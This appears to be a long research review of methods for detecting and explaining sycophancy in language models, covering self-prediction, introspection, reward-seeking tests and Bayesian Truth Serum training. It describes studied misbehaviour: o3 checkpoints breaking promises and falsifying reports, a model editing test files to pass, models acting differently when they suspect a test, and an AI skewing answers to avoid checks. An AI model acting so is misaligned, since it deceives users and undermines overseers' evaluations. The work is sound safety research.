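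The best probe came close to perfect separation on Qwen models with 9 billion parameters or more, but the probability those models gave to answering "Yes" or "No" worked about as well. The probe had a clear advantage on the smallest Qwen model and on two of NVIDIA's Nemotron models. Asking the model directly may be enough if it is large and hasn't learned to hide its reasons.

Requiring ten identical answers is a much stricter test of belief than the single answer Ying and colleagues used, but it still measures what the model believed before the pressure. A model may treat an answer key as good evidence, revise its judgment, and still encode that it would have answered differently without the key. The probe would then correctly detect the hint's influence without showing which answer the model now judges best.

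The model could also often work out the right reply to the follow-up question by comparing its answer with the key, because an answer matches the key if it follows the hint but not if it keeps to the original belief. The pairs used by Ying and colleagues would prevent this. The user suggests the model's own answer in half the conversations and a different one in the other half. The model can then agree with the user every time, and only its knowledge of what it would otherwise have said can distinguish the two cases.

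## Can a model predict its own behaviour?

In the proposed test, a tester asks a model for its best answer and for the answer it expects people to approve, then observes what it tells the user. The tester could also ask the model to predict what it would tell the user. Using this prediction in place of a real run would save little for a single chat message, because running the model takes about as much effort as asking it. It would save more where a real run is slow or risky, such as a long task with tools in which a user keeps pushing for the wrong conclusion.

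The third question also affects how far to trust a model's other reports about itself. If a model has information about itself that outsiders lack, its account of why it gave an answer deserves extra weight. If it has no such information, anyone who knows AI assistants well could have written the same account. Researchers call this privileged access. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes a standard for it: a model should be able to report its own state better than another model that has the same prompt and output.

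### Predicting the second letter of a reply

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) produced the first strong evidence of privileged access. They asked models to predict properties of their replies to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character of their reply if asked to complete "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u". They also asked whether a number would be even or whether the model would pick the more wealth-seeking option. The model had to answer without writing out its reasoning, and the researchers then ran the real prompt to check.

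Before fine-tuning, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. The researchers fine-tuned each model on about 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on six datasets not used in training. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. They also trained other models on the same examples, so that an outsider had the same information to learn from.

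| Model whose replies are predicted | Accuracy predicting itself | Accuracy of the outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

GPT-4o and Llama each predicted their own behaviour better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain both results. More data didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o stopped improving at predicting Llama after about 10,000 examples. However, GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was less than one percentage point.

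Another result suggests that the models were using more than the behaviour recorded in their training examples. Those examples contained only each model's most likely behaviour, yet the trained models could also estimate well how likely their other replies were. If a model names "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should give "a" a 70% chance of being the second character. Llama's average error on these estimates was 8.7 percentage points after training on its own behaviour, compared with 21.3 for an outside model.

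The researchers then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's replies. This training included no questions about GPT-4o itself. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, GPT-4o's self-predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself, working out internally what it would reply and then identifying the property it was asked about. This could explain why models failed to predict the length of a reply, the main character of a story or whether a film review would be positive, since a model probably can't work out a long text in one step. Training also didn't consistently improve performance on most other tests of self-knowledge.

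The models had no advantage in predicting their own sycophancy. Llama learned to predict whether it would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?", with 74.5% accuracy against a baseline of 50%. GPT-4o, trained on the same record of Llama's behaviour, reached 76.5%. The difficulty of predicting long replies doesn't obviously explain this, because Llama only had to say whether it would change an answer already in the conversation. Models also had no advantage in predicting the effect of a stated opinion. A tester may therefore forecast a model's sycophancy just as well by training a different model on the first model's past conversations.

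### Knowing oneself or knowing similar models

A model could also predict its own behaviour well without privileged access to its own workings. Models with similar training tend to behave alike, so one could predict another by considering what it would do itself. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) tests for privileged access by comparing models' answers to questions about language with the probabilities they assign to text. If a model had such access, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a very similar model. The study found no such advantage once it controlled for similarity.

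Other results favour privileged access but don't rule out this explanation. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), models trained to explain themselves did so better than other models trained to explain them, even more capable ones. Explanations were also better when the explainer was more similar to the target. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) replaced a model's explanation of its answer with one from another model that had given the same answer. In every model family tested, the model's own explanation was more useful for predicting its behaviour. But the replacements always came from a different family, so an explanation from a similar model in the same family might have worked as well.

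The result of the experiment that changed GPT-4o's behaviour is harder to explain by similarity between the models. The old and new versions were about as closely related as two models can be, yet the predictions still fitted the new version better. However, the experiment covered only short replies.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied a question closer to sycophancy by training models to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change their behaviour. Their system looks for odd behaviour in replies to ordinary prompts, then edits the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The trained models also got better at predicting whether their answer would change if a hint were removed from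 the prompt, which they hadn't been trained to do.

That is nearly the question of whether the user's opinion changed the answer, which F − F₀ tests by comparison with a control that omits the opinion. A good self-prediction could replace the control when nobody can run it. But Karvonen and colleagues don't claim that such predictions rely on privileged access, and the improvement could instead come from learning which kinds of edit usually matter.

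### Asking about the model and asking about AI in general

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether models know their own tendencies. They ran nine behavioural evaluations on nine models, including tests for giving in to pushback, lying under pressure, demographic bias and breaking a company's rules. They tested three of the models both with and without reasoning and counted each version separately, making twelve in total.

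In the sycophancy evaluation, a model answers multiple-choice questions in various academic subjects, and a user insists that a different option is correct. The researchers measured how often the model abandoned a correct answer in each subject. They also asked the model to forecast that rate, then calculated the correlation between the forecasts and the measured rates across subjects. A correlation of 1 means a perfect linear relationship, and 0 means none. A model that gave the same forecast for every subject scored 0.

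| Source of the forecast | All evaluations | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a description | +0.04 | +0.03 |
| The model, about AI agents in general, from a description | +0.16 | +0.19 |
| The model, about itself, shown its own past rates | +0.19 | +0.38 |
| A separate model, shown those past rates | +0.28 | +0.37 |
| The model, about itself, shown the exact test items | +0.24 | +0.37 |
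| The model, about AI agents in general, shown the exact items | +0.28 | +0.43 |
| Average of other models' forecasts about themselves, shown the exact items | +0.35 | +0.43 |
| Average measured behaviour of other models | +0.53 | +0.67 |

More information improved the forecasts, but asking a model about itself rather than about AI in general didn't. The difference between +0.24 and +0.28 is within the margin of error. The +0.35 for other models' forecasts doesn't necessarily mean that they know a model better than it knows itself, because averaging many forecasts removes noise and should bring some improvement. Comparing individual models is fairer. Their forecasts from the exact items correlated at +0.27 with their own behaviour and at +0.25 with other models' behaviour.

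These results would mean little if all models behaved alike, because a model would have nothing distinctive to know about itself. Only about 4% of the reliable variation in accuracy by subject was specific to a model, compared with about 97% on one test of rule-breaking. Sycophancy fell in between.

Sycophancy also provides one of the few hints of self-knowledge. Forecasts from the exact items added some information beyond the average behaviour of other models, with a partial correlation of +0.21. The forecasts may reflect self-knowledge, or they may have picked up something about the questions that the average for this set of models missed. Blandfort and Pawar had not specified this result in advance.

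Asking in the first person reliably made the forecasts more flattering. On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models forecast rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general when they had only a description of the evaluation, and 9 points lower when they saw its items. For sycophancy, the differences were 13 and 8 points respectively. When models saw the items, their sycophancy forecasts averaged 9 points too low for themselves and only 1 point too low for AI in general. On accuracy, where a high rate is good, the first-person forecasts were higher.

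Some of this may come from how models understand the question. When asked what "you" would do, they often seem to state a policy ("I would not"), but when asked about AI assistants, they estimate a frequency. In one comparison that changed only who the final question was about, 72% of the answers about "you" were exactly zero, compared with 49% of the answers about AI in general. Some models also rated themselves most resistant to sycophancy in the subjects where they gave in most.

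Self-reports from the larger models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) weren't detectably better than those from smaller models. They scored 0.02 higher, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to +0.17, so a modest improvement is still possible.

Training didn't help much either. When the researchers repeated the kind of training that Binder and colleagues had used, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy at predicting single replies rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its self-reports and its measured tendencies rose only from +0.18 to +0.19. This may be because a model computes its reply to a particular prompt and can learn to report it, but never computes how often it gives in across a whole subject. Training models directly on how often they showed each behaviour worked better for the behaviours in the training data. However, it also changed those behaviours, so the models' reports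 partly described how they had behaved before training.

The proposed test would ask about single replies, so the weak results on general tendencies don't show whether self-prediction could work there. Llama's lack of advantage on "Are you sure?" is more relevant, because that question was about single replies.

### Reporting what weighs in a decision

Models do better at reporting some influences on their choices. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary clients. In one case, the model chose a condo as Macbeth, based on five features such as floor area and ceiling height. The researchers gave each feature a random weight between −100 and +100. The training data showed only which condo Macbeth chose, so the models never saw the weights.

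In a separate conversation, each model reported how heavily it was weighing each feature. The reports correlated with the weights that the models' choices revealed, at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. When versions without the training on choices guessed the same weights, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about condos doesn't explain the result.

The researchers then trained the models to report weights accurately for half the clients and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Accuracy also improved for clients whose preferences the researchers had never trained into the models, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model.

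If this ability extended to conversation, a tester could ask a model how much weight it gives to being right and how much to pleasing the user. Its reply would reveal more about motive than a prediction of its answer would. But admitting to flattery is embarrassing in a way that preferring low ceilings is not, and the first-person question seems to distort embarrassing reports. A tester could check whether such reports are accurate by training one model to put a known weight on the user's approval and another to ignore it, then asking both how much weight they give it.

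Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether their models introspect. Training a model to prefer low ceilings may also have taught it to describe itself as preferring them, so it would not need to examine how it makes its choices.

### A learned self-description and introspection

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) distinguishes introspection from accurate self-description. A model can correctly call itself "a transformer-based language model" because it was trained to, without examining its own workings. To count as introspection, a report must be accurate and depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would produce a different report. The model must also represent the state internally before describing it, and must not infer the state from its own earlier output.

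A model that tells a tester "I sometimes agree with users too readily" may have learned to say this from articles about chatbots. The tester could check this by steering the model to be less sycophantic and asking again. If the answer doesn't change, it probably doesn't depend on how sycophantic the model is.

Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested for introspection by adding the direction for a concept to Claude models' activations and asking the models whether they noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable.

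Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) reviewed claims of model introspection in *Can LLMs Introspect?* and repeated two kinds of experiment with extra controls. In the first, models report whether a concept has been injected into their activations. The researchers gave four open models prompts that pushed them towards a concept without altering their activations. The models often reported an injection anyway, so they may have been detecting that something was unusual rather than what had caused it. The researchers couldn't run this check on the Claude models. In the second, models predict labels that researchers have derived from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input words did as well as the models, so success didn't require access to the activations.

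Singh and colleagues accept that Binder and colleagues' result is evidence of privileged access. But they also require a model to represent its own states as such, and a model can simulate its reply without doing so. Simulation would be enough for the proposed test, because a tester who wants to know whether the model would say "Sydney" needs an accurate prediction, however the model arrives at it.

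### Which questions depend on self-knowledge

The test could ask a model to judge an answer, predict a rater's response or predict its own behaviour. The negative results mostly apply to the model's predictions of its own behaviour.

| Question to the model | Subject of the question | Effect of the negative results |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is it that Canberra is the capital? | Australia | Little |
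| How likely is this user to approve of "Canberra"? | The user | Little |
| How likely are you to tell this user "Canberra"? | The model | Strong reason for doubt |

A model can say how confident it is that Canberra is Australia's capital by thinking about Australia, without examining itself. People can often do the same, and some philosophers hold that a person answers "Do I believe this?" by considering whether it is true. But how often a model gets geography questions right is a question about the model. Models shown the exact items forecast their own accuracy by subject about as well when asked about AI in general (+0.40) as when asked about themselves (+0.43).

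A model needs general knowledge of people to predict what a user will approve of, so it doesn't matter that this knowledge isn't about the model itself. It would matter if the tester then asked, "Did you say Sydney because the user would like it?" The model would then have to explain its own behaviour, and an answer that sounds reasonable may only describe how chatbots usually behave.

A tester who asks a model to predict its own behaviour can, as a control, also ask it to predict the behaviour of "a typical capable AI assistant". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives itself a 5% chance of telling the user "Sydney" and gives a typical assistant 20%, then says "Sydney" in 24% of its replies. The gap between the two predictions is, on its own, weak evidence that the model is hiding its sycophancy, because models tend to predict better behaviour for themselves than for AI in general.

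The control becomes more informative over many questions. For each question, the tester subtracts the forecast for a typical assistant from the model's forecast for itself, then subtracts other models' average rate of giving the wrong answer from this model's actual rate. If the model can predict how it differs from other assistants, the two differences should be positively correlated. Blandfort and Pawar calculated this correlation for four versions of their questions and got results between −0.03 and +0.05, none distinguishable from zero.

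The wording of the control can matter. When models had only a description that addressed them as "you", the question about AI in general did better than the first-person question. After the researchers rewrote the description in the third person, both questions did poorly (+0.06 and +0.07). When models saw the exact items, every version scored between +0.32 and +0.38. The tester should therefore show the model the full conversation instead of summarising it.

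A similar control would work for confessions. When a model admits that it told a user what they wanted to hear, the tester can show the same conversation to a different model and ask whether the reply was sycophantic. If the second model is right as often as the first, the tester has no reason to trust the confession more because it came from the model that wrote the reply.

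## Does expected approval cause the answer?

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and adds, "I think it's Sydney." The model predicts an 80% chance that the user would approve of "Sydney" and gives that answer. It may still have ignored the prediction when answering, and instead taken the user's remark as evidence that Sydney is the capital.

A simple rule helps to separate persuasion from approval. Suppose a model gives whichever answer has the highest value of

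c + λp,

where c is its credence in the answer, p is the approval it predicts and λ is the weight it puts on approval. With the invented numbers used earlier, Canberra scores 0.97 + 0.55λ and Sydney scores 0.02 + 0.80λ, so the model says "Sydney" only if λ is above 0.95/0.25 = 3.8. If the user's remark has already changed its credences to 0.70 and 0.28, λ only has to exceed 0.42/0.25, or about 1.7. If the remark makes Sydney the more credible answer, the model says "Sydney" even when λ is 0. Real models needn't follow this rule, but it shows how persuasion and approval can both contribute to a single answer.

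The signal F − F₀ doesn't separate them, because adding the user's view to a question changes both c and p. *THESIS-MoE* makes a similar comparison and defines sycophancy as a change of answer caused by the user's stated belief. That definition doesn't specify how the stated belief causes the change.

Models also give in more often when they are unsure, but this doesn't help much in deciding whether expected approval causes the answer. Guo and colleagues argue that conformity wouldn't depend on uncertainty if it came only from sycophancy learned in training. Under the rule above it would, because less approval is needed to outweigh a smaller gap in credence. To find out whether approval matters, a tester has to change p while holding c fixed. Two studies from 2026 tried something like this, and their results seem at first to disagree.

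### Changing what a model believes its grader rewards

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, studied approval from a grader rather than a user. Their paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is normally hard to detect because the grader usually rewards what the developers want.

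They therefore fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and users prefer explicit loops. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are swapped. The documents never show an AI acting on these preferences, since the model might simply imitate it. Both copies then write code, and the measure is

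(rate of comprehensions when the grader wants them and users don't) − (rate when users want them and the grader doesn't).

An earlier version changed only one party's preference, and it failed. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that EU law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and started using comprehensions. A model that learns only what the grader likes could similarly infer that users like it too. Giving the two parties opposite preferences removes this ambiguity.

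To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. But on the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader when the two conflicted. The researchers attribute this to that version's training rather than the method, partly because the original model already favoured the grader. Even so, that version is the most relevant of the three to testing for sycophancy.

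They then tested checkpoints (saved copies) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model must promise a supervisor never to use a certain file-editing tool, but can finish its coding job only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards task completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants task completion |
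|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Switching the grader's preference from honesty to task completion multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and about 68 at the late one. A second task, which tempts the model to falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

The 87% is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it saw any documents, so documents in which the grader rewards task completion had little effect, possibly because the model already assumed that graders reward finishing the task. Documents in which the grader rewards honesty changed the rate a great deal. The researchers also suspect that both sets of documents made honesty more prominent, which would lower both rates.

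On coding style, the late checkpoint generally favoured the grader more than the early one, while results for conflicts between the other parties changed much less. This suggests that later checkpoints weren't just more responsive to documents in general. But when the models reasoned about the documents, they mentioned almost only the grader's preferences, so some of the effect may come from which preference the model recalls rather than which party it chooses to satisfy. All the o3 results also come from a single training run.

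The method also detected the effects of training a model to cheat. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b that learned to pass coding tests by editing the test files. When the models chose between comprehensions and loops on short Python tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in Redwood's version. Similar training raised the shift in a second model, Kimi K2.5, from 2 points to 15. These figures don't measure how often the models lie.

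### Why the beliefs come from training

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would take much less work, but Højmark and colleagues avoided this for two reasons. First, the invented preferences are often implausible, and a model might not treat a prompt's claim that OpenAI's leadership insists on loops as true. Second, a prompt that sets a grader against another party looks like a test. GPT-5.5's output for a prompt that set the grader against OpenAI's leadership raised the possibility that it was a "trap to see if model chooses grading over OpenAI".

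The researchers tried prompts anyway, and the o3 checkpoints did lean towards the grader. A prompt can therefore detect reward-seeking, but the results did not consistently show that this tendency had grown during training. In two of the three places where the researchers put the information, the early checkpoint leaned towards the grader more than the late one did.

Small details could also reverse the result. With the conflict in the user's message, GPT-5.5 favoured the grader by 19 and 40 percentage points in two comparisons. When the researchers added a short tag naming the task "subtle_bug", which tends to make models think about being tested, the gaps became −9 and −5 points. It was rare for the o3 checkpoints to recognise a test and openly choose against the grader. More often, they speculated at length about the test's purpose, which made it hard to tell why they acted as they did.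 The late checkpoint was also generally worse at following instructions.

The proposed test avoids part of this problem by using separate conversations. A tester who varies the expected approval by describing the user in the prompt would still face it, and the second study used a prompt.

### When the user can't see the reply

Shapira and colleagues gave difficult multiple-choice questions to two Claude models (Sonnet 5 and Opus 5) and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra). In the comparison described earlier, a user's false claim shifted the models' answers by a similar amount whether the user or only a private grader would see the reply.

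The models might have ignored the notice about who would see the reply. To check, the researchers added a second decision to the same prompt. In one version, choosing RELAY earned 0.8 points if the user received the reply and nothing otherwise, while SAFE always earned 0.4, so the best choice depended on who would receive the reply. In other versions SAFE was always best, so a model couldn't succeed just by choosing RELAY whenever the user would see the reply. The models used the information about who would see the reply when it affected the best choice.

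Shapira and colleagues conclude that factual sycophancy is mostly a failure of in-context updating, the process by which a model revises its answers using information in the conversation. Updating is usually helpful, but in these cases the model gives an unsupported assertion too much weight.

Several other results support this. Models followed a source's false claim more often as its stated accuracy rose from 20% to 50% to 90%. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually adopted the source's. Models were especially likely to adopt a wrong answer from a lookup tool, and most did so nearly as often when the user only reported that the tool had returned it. A wish to please the user wouldn't explain why models side with a source against the user.

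Another result from the same study fits this account less well. In some prompts, the user expressed a wish, such as "I'd be pleased if you said B", which is no evidence that B is correct. Two small models gave up their correct answers at least as often in response to wishes as to beliefs or doubts. The rates were 57.7% for wishes and 57.4% for beliefs or doubts in Llama-3.1-8B, and 73.6% and 51.3% in Qwen2.5-7B. This may reflect a tendency to please the user, but the models may also have treated the wish as an instruction or repeated the option it named.

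### Weights that support both sycophancy and correction

The researchers also looked for a shared mechanism inside these two open models. They collected 512 examples of each model giving in to a user, then estimated how much removing each weight would reduce that behaviour. If ℓ is the model's loss on the sycophantic reply, setting a weight w to zero changes the loss by roughly −w × ∂ℓ/∂w. A large positive estimate means removing the weight should make the reply less likely. Of the billions of weights, they excluded those that mattered most for ordinary answers, then set the 1,000 with the highest estimates to zero.

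None of the examples involved an outside source or a correct suggestion, but removing the weights still made the models less responsive to both. The table shows how far a claim moved a model's log-odds towards the answer the claim named.

| Claim | Llama, before → after | Qwen, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| User backs a wrong answer, model was right | 5.59 → 3.63 | 16.37 → 9.42 |
| Reliable source backs the right answer, model was wrong | 6.14 → 2.86 | 24.86 → 18.72 |

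In Llama, the influence of a useful correction fell by 53%, while the influence of the user's error fell by only 35%. The result was better in Qwen, where the influence of a correction fell by 25% and that of an error by 42%. General abilities stayed close to their original level in both models. When the researchers repeated the search using only examples of updating on reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same. Repeating the original search with new examples of sycophancy gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, so sycophancy and updating on reliable sources depend on only some of the same weights.

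This result is good evidence that the behaviours are connected, but weaker evidence against approval as a cause. A model that answered to win the user's approval would also need to represent what the user had claimed, so removing the weights that do this would reduce both flattery and honest updating. The intervention also had no consistent effect on overly positive feedback or excessive validation, so the updating account may apply only to facts.

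The same connection appears when comparing whole models. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's 27% of the time, while Sonnet 5 adopted the user's 78% of the time and the source's 98% of the time. In half of these cases, the suggestion would have corrected a wrong initial answer. A test that measured only deference to the user's mistakes would make Opus 5 look much better than Sonnet 5, but would not show how rarely Opus 5 accepted well-supported corrections.

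One possible explanation is that Opus 5 was more confident in its original answers. But instructing a model not to be sycophantic also reduced its response to credible sources, even though the instructions mentioned only the user. Across the frontier models, the two reductions had a correlation of 0.87. Reducing sycophancy this way may make a model more stubborn.

### Do the findings conflict?

The audience experiment tests whether a model aims to please the user even when this doesn't raise its score. It doesn't test for reward-seeking, because in both conditions the model was meant to expect a score for correctness alone. A pure reward-seeker that believed this would try to give both audiences the correct answer, so the experiment would find no difference. The experiment's result is therefore compatible with the results from Højmark and colleagues.

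The studies also asked for different kinds of answer. On a factual question, the user's claim can change which answer the model judges to be true. But the choice between loops and comprehensions has no true answer for evidence in the prompt to support, and a model can break a promise while correctly judging that it is doing so.

In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) studied choices with no correct answer. They told six models to vote in a meeting on whether to display an apple or a banana. They gave each model a private preference and had the people it consulted prefer the other fruit. Four models conformed more when the ballot was public than when it was secret. Five conformed more when the vote would count in a performance review. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to a public ballot but reacted strongly to the review, which looks more like reward-seeking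 than a wish to be liked.

Bito and colleagues distinguish this normative conformity, which aims at acceptance, from informational conformity, which treats other people as a source of evidence. Five of the six models also conformed more when the others had seen the room and noted its lighting. In Llama 70B, the two kinds of pressure changed the activations in different directions up to about layer 25. But the prompts explicitly described the social situation, so the models may have been playing an office worker. Højmark and colleagues' warning about recognising a test applies here too.

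The o3 checkpoints also had no safety training, whereas Shapira and colleagues tested finished products. The evidence suggests that expected approval matters more for what a model does, or chooses when nothing is at stake, than for which facts it states. This is a guess, because no experiment here varied only the type of question.

A tester could combine the two designs. One copy of a model would train on documents in which users reward correction and graders reward agreement, and another on documents in which users reward agreement and graders reward correction. Both would then receive the same message from a user suggesting that Sydney is the capital of Australia. If their answers differed, the cause would probably be their different beliefs about approval. The tester would first need to check that the documents had changed which answers the copies expect to be approved, but not how likely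 they think each answer is to be true. The test would not show whether the user's expected approval or the grader's was responsible. A third copy, trained on documents in which both reward correction, could help to settle that.

### When to ask for the best answer

If Shapira and colleagues are right, the proposed test has a more immediate problem than identifying a motive, because the user's remark can change which answer the model judges best. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the remark lowers the model's credence in Canberra from 0.97 to 0.35 and raises its credence in Sydney from 0.02 to 0.60. If the tester asks for the best answer with the remark in the conversation, the model says "Sydney", which matches the answer it expects the user to approve, so the test misses the error. If the tester asks in a fresh conversation, the model says "Canberra", and the test flags it for hiding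 a judgement it no longer held after the remark.

The tester needs both measurements:

| Best answer without the remark | Best answer with the remark | Answer given to the user | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Canberra | Canberra | The model resisted |
| Canberra | Canberra | Sydney | The model withheld its best answer |
| Canberra | Sydney | Sydney | The remark changed its judgement |
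| Canberra | Sydney | Canberra | Its answers are unstable, or the question itself affected it |

Approval is a plausible explanation for the second row. In the third, the tester still has to ask whether the change was reasonable. The user's remark moved the odds of Canberra over Sydney from 0.97/0.02, or 48.5, to 0.35/0.60, or about 0.58. By Bayes' rule, this is justified only if the user would be about 83 times as likely to suggest Sydney when Sydney is the capital as when Canberra is. Many people mistake Sydney for the capital, so the remark can't be nearly that informative. The model has updated far too much, even if it sincerely reports its new opinion.

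A model is sometimes right to update. *BASIL* compares models' probabilities with those given by Bayes' rule, and finds that sycophancy increases the error when a model already updates too much on the evidence. When a model updates too little, sycophancy usually brings it closer to the right probability by accident. A tester who looked only at accuracy could mistake this for better judgement.

*Pander Score* uses questions about the world on which users are unlikely to know anything the model doesn't, and it screens out prompts that contain new evidence. Almost any change in the model's answer is then excessive. This approach won't work for questions about a quarrel with a friend, because the user's account supplies most of the facts.

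A model that has already told the user "Sydney" may defend that answer when the tester asks for its credences. It seems better to copy the conversation through the user's remark, let the model answer the user in one copy, and ask for its credences in the other. Even then, the model may take the remark as a cue to pretend to agree. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that it can be hard to tell whether a prompt has changed a model's beliefs or just drawn it into a role.

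In longer conversations, one measurement won't be enough. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) pressured GPT-4o for ten turns after it made a correct medical decision. The model typically first changed its answer around turns four to six. Simple disagreement caused the most changes (22.7%), but the model usually returned to its original answer. When the user named a wrong answer, the model changed less often but was more likely to stay with the new answer. A temporary change suggests the model kept its original judgement, while a lasting one gives more reason to think it was persuaded. Asking for its credences after each turn would be a better way to tell.

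Extended persuasion can also change what newer models say they believe. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted in up to 72.7% of cases when the persuader offered information and 65.7% when the persuader appealed to empathy. An appeal to empathy may contain little evidence, so the shifts that followed such appeals are harder to defend as reasonable updating.

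Studies of models' internals conflict on whether a model retains its original answer. Chen and colleagues found that a stated opinion affects how a model retrieves the answer in the first place. But *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes work by Wang and colleagues in which models overrode their knowledge in the later layers. If that is right, a tester might still be able to recover the best answer from earlier layers even if the model reports "Sydney" when asked privately. A tester who relied on the private report would then put the model in the third row when it belonged in the second.

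### Sycophancy without a reward for agreement

A model could also learn to agree with users because they are less likely to check an answer they already believe. Cheng and Reshidi develop this idea in a mathematical model of a user and an AI company in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026). The user doesn't know whether the AI is as reliable on her question as the company advertises. The company wants her to think it is, and gains nothing directly when the AI agrees with her.

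Suppose the user expects a house to sell for $400,000, and the evidence leads the AI to estimate $440,000. A more reliable AI would rely more on its evidence and less on the user's expectation, so its estimates would tend to be further from $400,000. A less reliable AI can imitate it by exaggerating. If nobody checks, the best strategy is to multiply each departure from the user's expectation by

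√(β_H / β_L),

where β_H is the weight the advertised AI would put on its evidence and β_L is the weight the actual AI puts on its own. Cheng and Reshidi use 0.97 and 0.30 as an example, which gives a factor of about 1.8. The AI would then say $472,000. If the user checks a quarter of all answers at random, the factor falls to 1.19 and the AI says about $448,000. It exaggerates somewhat even if she checks every answer.

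The result changes if the user mainly checks answers that surprise her. An unreliable AI's estimates tend to be further from the truth, so each check damages its reputation even when it answered honestly. It can avoid some checks by moving its answers towards what the user expects. In one example, the user almost never checks unsurprising answers and checks very surprising ones about a quarter of the time. The AI's best strategy is then to be sycophantic for the 85% or so of estimates nearest to her expectation and to exaggerate the rest.

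Cheng and Reshidi call an answer sycophantic if it is closer to the user's view than the AI's own best estimate is, which is close to the definition in the proposed test. Someone using the test could therefore detect the behaviour but mistake its cause. The AI might correctly predict that the user will approve of a lower estimate, but give that estimate because the company's strategy favours it for attracting less scrutiny.

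A tester could separate the two explanations by changing how the user checks answers while keeping her opinion the same. If she always looks up the sale price afterwards, Cheng and Reshidi's theory predicts that the AI will exaggerate, whereas an AI that simply wants to agree with her would still move its estimate towards $400,000. They haven't tried this on a real language model, and their theory assumes that the company chooses the best possible strategy in advance and that the user knows that strategy. Ordinary training might produce something similar if raters looked harder at answers that surprised them. In that case, paying raters for accuracy instead of agreement wouldn't remove the incentive unless they also checked the answers they already believed.

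## Can training on an answer plus a prediction reduce sycophancy?

Developers could also use a pair of reports like the one in the proposed test to train a model. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) rewarded a small model for its answer together with a prediction of how others would answer. The model became much less likely to change its answer when a user stated an opinion. The model wasn't predicting what people would approve, so the experiment doesn't test the proposal, but it is the closest training experiment to it.

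The reward comes from the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Dražen Prelec of MIT introduced in 2004 to reward honest survey answers that nobody can check.

### Paying for answers that beat the prediction

Each respondent gives an answer and predicts what share of the group will give each possible answer. Let x̄_k be the share who gave answer k, and ȳ_k the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. A respondent who gives answer k, and predicts a share y_j for each answer j, earns

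ln(x̄_k / ȳ_k) + Σ x̄_j ln(y_j / x̄_j),

where the sum runs over all the answers. The part before the plus sign is the information score, which is positive if the answer is more common than the group predicted. The rest is the prediction score, which is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other.

Suppose six of ten respondents say "true", four say "false", and all ten predict that 75% will say "true". Everyone's prediction score is 0.6 × ln(0.75/0.60) + 0.4 × ln(0.25/0.40), or −0.05.

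| Answer | Respondents | Information score | Prediction score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "True" | 6 | ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22 | −0.05 | −0.28 |
| "False" | 4 | ln(0.40/0.25) = +0.47 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

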